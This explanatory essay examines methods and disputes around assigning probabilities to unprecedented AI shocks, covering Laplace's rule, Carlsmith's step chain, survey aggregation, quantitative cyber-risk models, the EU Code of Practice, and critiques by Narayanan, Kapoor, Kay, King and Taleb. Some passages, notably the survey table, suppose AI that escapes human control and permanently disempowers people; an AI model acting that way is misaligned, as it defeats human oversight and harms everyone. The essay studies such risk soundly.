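No AI failure has yet closed every bank in a large country for a day. To estimate the chance of one, a forecaster in 2026 might count the years since 2016, when companies were starting to use modern machine learning widely. With ten event-free years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, for the next year. Another forecaster might count from 1956, when researchers gave the field its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College. Seventy event-free years give 1/72, or 1.4%. For at least one such failure in the next ten years, the rule gives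 48% and 12% respectively. Counting in months instead of years makes little difference (120 event-free months give about 9% for the next twelve), so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of reference class, which here is set by the starting year.

Neither class fits well. Banks could hardly have suffered such a failure in 1960, when they did not depend on AI, so the early years provide little evidence. Even the years since 2016 are not equal trials, because banks have come to use AI more. A forecaster can give each class some weight, and equal weights would produce 4.9%, but choosing the weights is a matter of judgement. Knight recognised this difficulty when he noted that a loose enough idea of similarity will always yield a class.

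Laplace's rule can also produce incoherent probabilities. In the first year of a new technology, when n is zero, it gives any event a probability of 50%. Three mutually exclusive outcomes would then total 150%, and anyone who traded at those prices would face a sure loss. The rule gives a starting point, which a forecaster still has to reconcile with other beliefs.

### Multiplying along a chain

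A forecaster who finds no good reference class can split an event into steps that must all happen. They estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, then multiply the probabilities, as with the crash and the bank failure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in 2021 to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe before 2070. His six steps gave about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to about 10%.

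*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's essay contest, adapted Carlsmith's chain for a survey of 42 people interested in the risk. The survey's premise was that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It covered only catastrophes in which the AI is out of control, so the third step excludes those that people deliberately use AGI to cause.

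| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Average answer | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| AGI that does what people intend is much harder to build than AGI that only looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| It meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
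| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe for humans | 87.2% | 18.7% |

Respondents' direct estimates of the overall probability averaged 23.2%, fairly close to the product. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave higher estimates, with a product of 29.6% and a direct average of 39.1%. People who study a danger for a living may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already worried.

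Multiplying the averages hides how much people disagreed about each step, so the essay used a method by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to study why we see no alien civilisations. Each of 5,000 simulations picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. About 51% of the results were below 3%, so the median (the middle result) was just under 3%. The essay puts the mean at "perhaps around 15%". It should be close to 18.7%, because the mean of a product of independent draws equals the product of their means.

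A two-step example shows why the mean is higher than the median. Suppose each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%, with a mean of 25% and a median of 9%. The product is high only when both steps are high. In the survey, about 5% of the simulated results were 50% or more, and these raised the mean well above the median.

The essay's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean, which very small values pull down sharply, not the ordinary mean or the median. The essay concludes that the risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think, but this does not follow for someone setting a price, who needs the ordinary mean. If you think the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or 29%, your fair price for a ticket is 15% of its payout. The essay is more persuasive in arguing that funders should pay for research into whether the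 risk is very low or very high, since a figure of 15% does not show that difference.

The result also depends on treating the steps as independent. If the two steps in the small example were always either both low or both high, the product would be 1% or 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. The essay calls its own method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Its claim that the risk is more likely than not below 3% also fails in two of its own checks, one using only the expert answers and the other using adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In those checks, only 35% to 40% of results were below 3%.

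### Pooling several people's judgement

A group can produce any of these estimates. Under de Finetti's squared-error measure, the error of the group's average forecast is never larger than the average of its members' errors. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 50%, and it does not happen. Their errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, while the average forecast of 30% has an error of 0.09. If the event does happen, their errors average 0.53, and the average forecast has an error of 0.49.

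A pooled forecast can still be poor, because averaging does not remove a mistake that every forecaster shares. The result also depends on how the forecasts are combined. For example, forecasts of 1%, 5% and 30% have a mean of 12% and a median of 5%. Organisers often ask experts to answer alone, discuss their reasons, and then revise their answers before combining them. This lets experts share information while limiting the influence of whoever speaks first. Forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on how accurate pooled forecasts are, mostly over short periods.

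### Risk models for advanced AI

A causal risk model traces the steps from a source of danger to a harm and estimates how likely and how severe each outcome is. Engineers have long used such models for nuclear power stations and aircraft. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published papers proposing them for advanced AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers mostly measure what an AI system can do, which is only one input to the risk. The paper treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief that new evidence can change, much as Ramsey and de Finetti did.

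*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the detailed method. For a cyber attack, the method multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In an invented example, 50 groups making 4 attempts each, with a 5% success rate and $2 million of damage per success, would cause an expected $20 million of harm a year. If AI raised those figures to 60 groups, 6 attempts, 8% and $2.5 million, expected harm would rise to $72 million, more than three times as much, although no single factor would have risen by more than 60%.

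Analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method. They then use past frequencies and incident reports to estimate each factor for attackers without AI. Next, they choose tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could reliably solve tasks up to a given level. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Finally, a computer draws values from these ranges many times and runs them through a Bayesian network, a diagram that links events by conditional probabilities. The result is a distribution of possible yearly damage.

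As a check, the team secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention and that the false values were implausible. It is weaker evidence that the other nine were right, because one person may accept a figure that another would reject.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. For seven of them, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. But nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. For the rest, the team used language models to simulate experts, and one human reviewed their answers. The simulated experts gave more confident estimates than the human ones, especially about more capable AI. Simulated experts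 that run on the same language model are likely to share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

The method also leaves out some sources of harm. The network can include a term for routes to harm that nobody has modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. They expect to underestimate total harm when rare attacks cause extreme damage. They also do not model the tendency for more people to attack when success becomes more likely, which would raise expected harm further. They do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. It can help with attacks on banks or power grids, but it was not designed for gradual effects on people's influence over government.

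### What developers must estimate under the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code published in July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The signatories listed there include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of that chapter said they had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

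*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, model how it could arise, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must use methods that are at least state of the art, but they do not have to give numbers. They may report a probability range with a range of damage in euros, or describe a risk as "moderate" or as unlikely with a high impact. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* overstates the requirement when it says this step quantifies probability and severity.

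Developers also don't have to use numbers when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must define risk levels by what a model can do, and may add risk estimates. They must leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including how accurate similar past assessments have been. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, giving either a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories have discussed combining these forecasts across companies, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

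Before releasing a model, developers must send the EU's AI Office their estimates, their assumptions, and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. The conditions may prove more useful than the estimates, because a regulator can check whether one has occurred even if the developer never gave a percentage.

### What the numbers are for

Defenders of these numbers value them partly because they allow comparison. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to set similar limits for AI. Within one model, numbers also show which step contributes most to the risk, and so where a safeguard would help most. Words like "low" are less useful here, because one person may mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000.

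With a numerical probability, a forecaster can also calculate how far new evidence should change an opinion. Suppose a regulator gives a serious AI-related bank failure a 2% chance this year, then sees a warning sign that is five times as likely before such a failure as otherwise. The odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, and the probability to about 9%. A regulator who had said only that a failure was possible would have no clear way to work out how much the warning sign should increase their concern.

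The third benefit is accountability. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and recorded losses do not change, something in the model is probably wrong. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is harder to refute. Murray and colleagues also published their cyber estimates so that other experts could see where they disagreed. A single forecast of an unprecedented shock is much harder to check, because a 5% probability is compatible with the shock happening or not happening. Defenders of such forecasts would test each one as part of a larger set, by checking whether about one in twenty of the events given a 5% probability took place.

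Proponents of assigning a probability to any event make a modest claim, that an explicit estimate with stated assumptions is easier to correct than a vague one. They do not claim that the probabilities describe a physical property of the world, or that everyone with the same evidence must agree. Their case also does not depend on great accuracy. Touzet and colleagues say that quantitative methods are not necessarily more accurate than others, and warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. The cyber modelling team advises against using its exact results for decisions yet.

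### Coherent but badly founded

Someone who assigns a 99% chance to a worldwide banking collapse tomorrow, and a 1% chance to no collapse, is coherent. They would probably lose a great deal of money betting at those odds, but no set of bets would guarantee them a loss. We therefore cannot use the sure-loss argument to tell a well-founded forecast from a foolish one. Kay and King go further and deny that any of the methods above provides a proper basis for assigning a probability to a unique event.

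De Finetti accepted that coherence leaves people free to disagree, and compared it to logic, which rules out contradictions but doesn't determine what people should believe. Many later defenders add that a person should match known frequencies where these exist, take account of all the relevant evidence, and be able to explain the probability they assign. By that standard, the person who expects a collapse tomorrow is making a mistake, because banks have opened on almost every working day in living memory.

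Defenders also point out that people who start with different probabilities tend to agree once they have seen enough of the same evidence. This takes longer for rare events than for common ones. Suppose one forecaster uses Laplace's rule, and another uses the same rule but starts as if she had already seen 98 years without the event. After ten event-free years, their probabilities for the next year are 1/12 and 1/110, a ninefold difference. After a thousand, they are 1/1,002 and 1/1,100, which is close enough for most purposes, but people planning for AI cannot wait that long.

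Two people can both say 5% on very different evidence. A cloud provider may have seen 50 failures in 1,000 trials, for which Laplace's rule gives 5.1%. A forecaster may know only that 18 years have passed without some new kind of disaster, for which the same rule gives exactly 5%. If each then sees one more trial in which the event happens, the provider's estimate rises to 5.2% and the forecaster's to 9.5%. Defenders can say that the theory captures the difference, since it predicts how far each person will revise their estimate. But someone who hears only "5%" cannot tell how much evidence is behind it.

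## The case that such probabilities have no basis

Critics argue that there is too little evidence for a figure like a 5% chance of an unprecedented AI shock for governments to use it at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology.

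Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about human extinction caused by AI, and they objected only to using such forecasts in public policy. In their view, a government that restricts AI companies has to explain its reasons, because a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people are free to ignore them. A forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by citing past cases, working from a theory, or asking for trust in their own judgement, but they argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

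### Past cases and theories

Forecasts based on past cases get worse as the cases become less similar to the event. Car insurers' estimates might differ by 20% depending on which drivers they study, which is tolerable. Political events are harder to forecast this way. No country had left the euro by 2015, so the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent. Forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

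They treat this as a matter of degree, so their conclusion about extinction does not automatically apply to smaller shocks with closer precedents, such as a banking crisis.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer larger ones are. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Attempts to do something similar for AI often assume that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain to match human intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and it leaves open whether people would keep control of such a machine.

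A long record of events is not enough without a theory of this kind. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The study found a regular pattern in which deadlier attacks were steadily rarer. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will kill everyone in the next 50 years. Titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the pattern holds over about three powers of ten in death toll and the calculation extends it over another seven. If the line on the graph curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times smaller.

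Estimating an event's probability by splitting it into steps can also go badly wrong. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, by giving him a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later accepted that 2% was far too low, though one surprising result can't show that it was wrong. titotal thinks the most likely mistake was ignoring how much success at one stage raised the odds at the next. The simulated chains of steps towards an AI catastrophe share this weakness.

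### Personal judgement and track records

Without a close precedent or a theory, forecasters rely on their own judgement. In late 2022 the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity. Few changed their minds. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to read on the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found much the same speculation about AI takeovers that anyone might offer.

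The wording of a question can make an even bigger difference. FRI asked 912 American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. It then gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". titotal reports that the median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. This is good evidence that most of these people had no settled probability in mind. Regular forecasters may be harder to sway, but their disagreements suggest that they don't have a common basis for their answers either.

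Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past accuracy may not justify trust in new predictions, because skill in one field may not carry over to another. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing. They add that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters who exaggerate very small probabilities.

To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. One reports it exactly, while the other never gives less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecast different events, it takes about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better squared-error score. With a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more, it still takes about a hundred million. They conclude that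 nobody could detect such a bias in practice.

That conclusion is too strong. Most of the trillion forecasts are needed because the two people answer different questions and have different luck. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. A simpler test is to pool one person's small probabilities. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, that result had only about a 5% chance by their own figures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). People can therefore detect exaggerated small probabilities if they ask enough questions about rare events. They would still have to find hundreds of events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for the result to be relevant, which is the same problem as finding a reference class.

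Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may also push estimates up, because a logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone with a wide range of estimates should rationally report a figure near the top, but they state more accurately in a footnote that these scoring rules reward reporting the mean. A reader may mistake the mean for what the forecaster thinks most likely.

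### What happens when a number reaches a decision-maker

Kay and King criticize invented probabilities in general. Before American forces raided Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout, one member of the CIA team was 95% certain that he was there. Others said 80%, and some said 40% or even 30%. Kay and King recount that President Obama later complained of getting "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". They think he should have begun by asking what was going on.

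Obama could at least see from the numbers how far his advisers disagreed, which a single agreed figure of 60% would have hidden. The numbers didn't show him why they disagreed, including whether the most confident advisers had seen better evidence or were just less cautious. He needed an account of the evidence to learn that, and he could use the numbers to find the points on which to question people.

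Kay also rejects the argument that people without consistent probabilities expose themselves to a sure loss. He says that rational people do not bet on most things, and that no bookmaker can profit from his not knowing which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup. He is right about the horse race, because he can decline to bet. But a government deciding whether to restrict an AI system cannot avoid choosing, just as the hospital managers cannot avoid choosing whether to pay for a backup.

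Another reply disputes Kay and King's description of one of Silver's calculations as "meaningless". R-bloggers' *Reading ‘Radical Uncertainty’* (2026) argues that a probability always has a meaning within the model that produced it, and that there is no "true" probability for the modeller to find. This answers the charge of meaninglessness but leaves open whether the model is good enough for a minister to act on. UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King’s uncertainty* (2020) recommends keeping the models but giving them wide error bars and allowing for unknown events. For Kay and King, the difficulty remains that nobody can list all the outcomes, according to a CFA Institute review of their book.

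Even well-founded probabilities can mislead people who are not used to interpreting them. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. This baffled experts, because 15% is a very high chance of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor say experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

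A cost-benefit calculation done properly could still justify either a modest research budget or a halt to AI development, depending on whose estimate of extinction risk the government uses. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 800,000. Expert estimates differ by at least that factor of 100.

A single probability may also be the wrong figure for a minister, who needs to know how a policy would change it. A reader's comment on the 2024 essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name, compares AI with asteroids. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of a catastrophic impact is close to zero, but it would be a mistake to abandon asteroid defence for that reason. Astronomers can separate the natural danger from the human response. This is harder for AI because companies try to make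 their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so nobody can say what "no safety effort" would look like. Forecasters could give one probability with a policy and another without it, but they would need evidence for both.

### When a correct probability misses the size of the loss

Suppose forecasters could get such probabilities right. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about extreme events, argues that a correct answer to a yes-or-no question can still be a poor guide to a decision. In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), he and Tetlock distinguished predicting whether an event will happen from being exposed to its effects. A bet on whether a crash will happen pays a fixed sum, while a bank's loss depends on how deep the crash is. Taleb adds in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real-World Payoffs* (2020) that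 people who are good at yes-or-no forecasts may do badly when the payoff depends on the size of the event.

The gap is widest when losses have fat tails, meaning that rare extremes dominate the average. In an invented example, two countries have the same chance of an AI failure that costs more than $1 billion. Losses ten times larger are 100 times rarer in country A, but only about 12.6 times rarer in country B.

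| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion | 5% | 5% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $100 billion | 0.0005% | 0.03% |
| Average size of losses above $1 billion | $2 billion | $11 billion |
| Expected yearly cost of these losses | $100 million | $550 million |

A forecaster who says 5% is right in both countries, but a government that sets aside $100 million a year will be far short in country B. The government would not discover the mistake quickly. Half of country B's losses above $1 billion are below $1.9 billion, while the worst 1% account for about two-thirds of the total cost. After 20 such losses, which would take about 400 years to occur, there would still be an 82% chance that none had been among the worst 1%. The average also depends heavily on the largest possible loss. If country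 B could not lose more than $10 trillion, its average loss would fall from $11 billion to about $7 billion.

No one knows whether losses from AI failures look more like country A's or country B's. Shared suppliers and forced selling could both produce fat tails, since they can turn a small fault into a very large loss. Forecasters can learn more by asking about several sizes of loss, as in the first three rows of the table, but they have the least evidence about the largest losses.

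Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo criticised forecasting tournaments more directly in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2022), which was mainly about pandemics. They argued that policy should concentrate on preventing extreme losses, since a single best guess gives little information about them. Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2023) that the tournaments were designed to help intelligence analysts make better judgements, not to estimate such extremes, and so needed questions that could be answered soon. Tetlock and his coauthors saw no conflict between improving probabilities and paying more attention to systemic risk. In their view, forecasters try to detect real dangers without raising many false alarms, whereas Taleb's group accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a disaster.

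They admitted that it was unclear how far forecasting methods could improve judgements about rare disasters, but asked how Taleb's group could justify very costly precautions without tacitly judging how likely those disasters were. One answer is that repeated small chances of ruin add up. A 1% yearly chance becomes 63% over a century, but a one in a million yearly chance becomes only 0.01%, so this answer still requires some idea of the size of the risk.

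### Uncertainty that needs its own name

The word "risk" is part of the problem, because the EU's AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and anyone who applies that definition literally needs a probability. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that regulators also need an account of severe uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that no one can meaningfully quantify.

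Zanotti and colleagues borrow three components of risk from disaster planning. In an earthquake, the hazard is the earthquake itself, the exposure is the people and buildings in the area, and the vulnerability is how easily the earthquake could harm them. All three are hard to estimate for a general-purpose AI system. People can use it for tasks its developers never considered, so the developers cannot list every misuse, or say who would be affected and how badly. Some misuses are easy to foresee, such as someone tricking a code-writing system into producing malware, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to put a probability on this before people are using the system on a large scale.

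Investigators can count cases of malware once many people use the system, so some of this uncertainty is temporary, although a more capable system may bring much of it back. Severe uncertainty also covers misuses nobody has thought of, and better records cannot reduce that part. The philosophers do accept ranges and imprecise probabilities as ways of quantifying uncertainty where the evidence allows it.

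Their division into components also shows what people can do without a probability. A city can strengthen its buildings even if nobody can say when the next earthquake will come. A hospital can train its staff to work without an AI system, which will help whether the system fails because of a bug, an attack or a bankrupt supplier.

### Resilience in place of a forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor built a wider policy on this idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform society as fast as people and organisations can adapt. Following the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, they define resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm. A government builds resilience by acting before a shock to limit the damage it does.

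"AI as Normal Technology" sorts resilience policies into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI might weaken, such as a free press. The second builds knowledge and technical skill in government. The third includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and defences against dangers already identified. The paper argues that these three would help whatever happens with AI. The fourth, which includes encouraging companies to release powerful models that anyone can download and modify, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

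Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the last group cautiously, while staying ready to change course. Their refusal to use probabilities is hardest to maintain here. Someone who gave uncontrollable superintelligence a 50% chance probably wouldn't accept the risk of open models to increase competition. Their recommendation makes sense only if they consider that outcome fairly unlikely, at least for now, so they face the same question that Tetlock and his coauthors put to Taleb.

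*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, is more pessimistic about prediction than the 2024 essay, which recommended forecasts of AI's economic effects as more achievable and useful than forecasts of extinction. The guide says that AI's social effects over the next three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if the technology stops improving, and warns against the "false comfort of prediction". The two views are compatible if economic effects are easier to measure than other social effects, but the guide is less encouraging about forecasting either. It also extends the call for resilience from catastrophes to diffuse harms.

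*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary regulation. It argues that restrictions need a stronger justification when they rest on harms that have not yet happened, burden companies for what others might do, or bypass normal democratic procedures. The essay estimates that keeping dangerous capabilities out of public reach would work for a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up. It cites cybersecurity as a precedent. Governments did not limit access to computers when the first internet worms spread, and software companies learned to find and repair weaknesses faster.

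This history supports building resilience, but it also shows the harm of building it late. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that early attackers did great damage, that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that American governments have invested too little. They also concede that restricting access for a few months could be valuable if defenders used the time to prepare.

They have since paid more attention to the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research and speed up their own improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says their framework is correct unless a discontinuity such as this one occurs. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL that will try to measure progress towards such a discontinuity. They still say that resilience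 "must become central", and a September 2026 copy of *At a glance*, the newsletter's guide to its own work, lists the 2024 essay among their foundational writings. They have not given the discontinuity a probability. They propose looking for signs of it, which would let a government react without first agreeing on the odds.

### What forecasters reply

People who defend forecasts of rare events say that everyone makes such forecasts, with or without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is "negligible", a word that, like "low", people can interpret in different ways.

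Two people who write down their probabilities can also work out what evidence would change their minds. Suppose a sceptic gives an AI catastrophe a chance of one in a million and a worried colleague gives it 10%. Both believe that a catastrophe could only happen after AI had helped someone shut down a national power grid. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance, and the colleague gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's probability of catastrophe should rise a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, and the colleague's only to 12.5%. They have found an event that would surprise the sceptic much more than the colleague, and they can look for early signs of it. This works even if neither starting figure has much evidence behind it.

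Defenders also point to forecasts that moved in the right direction while commentators disagreed. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. The forecasters combined scattered evidence into a useful warning, but they could watch Russian troops gathering at the border, and Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014. Their success is weaker evidence that forecasters could do the same for an event without precedent.

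The two sides are closer on questions with clear answers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting further ones. They agreed with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 96% chance of machines matching human intelligence before 2040, because the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. For the same reason, they thought the forecast revealed little about whether AI would replace workers.

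### Ignorance counts against low estimates too

Nobody can be confident that a risk is small if it can't be estimated. A reader at AI Snake Oil raised this objection to the 2024 essay, which says that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor could hardly know that if the subject is as obscure as they claim. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says existential threats are a valid worry, but expects AI's large effects to take decades. This is a forecast about an unprecedented technology, although he bases it on how slowly people adopted earlier ones.

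Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of the objection. They examine why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low, because people use high estimates to justify limits on freedom, and they argue that whoever wants those limits should carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, and it can settle what a government does by default. But it isn't evidence that the danger is small, and people who think the default itself could be fatal have little reason to accept it.

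Doubting a model moves a person's estimate towards what they believed before they had it, which can make the outlook worse as well as better. Suppose someone's model gives a catastrophe a 90% chance, but they only half trust it. If they would otherwise have said 1%, their overall probability is 45.5%. If they would otherwise have said 50%, it is 70%. An optimist who half trusts a model that gives 0.1%, and would otherwise have said 10%, should say about 5%. People may also disagree about what probability to start from.

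### Two ways of reporting a belief

Some of these disputes are about how people speak. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes two norms. Under inside-view norms, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under Knightian norms, they first adjust that answer for flaws or gaps in the model that they cannot identify. He uses "Knightian" more loosely than economists do, to include outcomes nobody has thought of. In his example, someone asking two centuries ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could not have considered computer science, which did not yet exist.

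Suppose Anna says there is a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe. Ben agrees with all her reasoning but thinks there is a 60% chance that any model of such a distant event misses something essential. That leaves 36% for a catastrophe (90% of the remaining 40%), 4% for no catastrophe and 60% that he cannot assign to either. If he reports only the 36%, he and Anna appear to disagree about AI, when they actually disagree about how far to trust the model. Cleo also says 36%, but she trusts her model fully and thinks AI is less dangerous than Anna and Ben do. She and Ben therefore give the same figure despite substantial disagreement.

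Ngo advises people speaking to a wide audience to describe their models, for example by saying that they see very few plausible ways for humanity to survive. Listeners can then examine the reasons before deciding how much to trust them. This would have helped Anna and Ben, but it would not have resolved their disagreement. A commenter on Ngo's post argues that such disputes are often about how to reason about AI, and that politer wording won't settle them. The disagreement can also affect policy, since Ben has more reason than Anna to spend money preparing for surprises.

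It is not obvious what Ben should do with his 60%. He can honestly answer 36% if asked whether there will be a catastrophe and 4% if asked whether people will avoid one, but these add up to only 40%. Ngo says that people usually assign the remainder to the side without the burden of proof, and admits that this is unprincipled. On Ben's figures, the chance of a catastrophe could be anywhere from 36% to 96%.

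## Ranges and degrees of support in place of one probability

Ben could also report the whole range, from 36% to 96%, without picking a number inside it. Many philosophers, statisticians and engineers recommend something like this when evidence is weak. Like defenders of subjective probability, they think people should state their uncertainty in numbers. But they agree with Kay and King that one number can make a guess look more precise than it is.

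### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known argument for this position is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You can bet on red or black to win $100, and many people prefer red. You then choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow and one that wins on black or yellow, and many of the same people prefer the second.

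No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Call the probabilities of the three colours r, b and y. Someone who prefers red to black because it is likelier to win must think that r > b. If they also prefer a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow for the same reason, they must think that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r. Both popular bets have a known chance of winning, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. The chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red or yellow anything from 1/3 to 1.

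Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that these choices are deliberate and orderly. He had put such questions to leading economists and statisticians, and several, including Savage, kept their answers after thinking about how they conflicted with Savage's theory. Ellsberg thought many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest. A minority consistently preferred the unknown odds, which he considered just as reasonable.

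Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied by combining the bets into two packages, in which a coin toss decides which bet you get. In the first, heads gives you the bet on red and tails the bet on black or yellow. In the second, heads gives you the bet on black and tails the bet on red or yellow. The first package contains both popular bets, so people who favour those bets should prefer it, but each package wins half the time whatever colour comes out. Ellsberg answered that Raiffa had changed the problem. That is true, because the coin turns unknown odds into known ones, but it also shows how easily people can remove the uncertainty they dislike.

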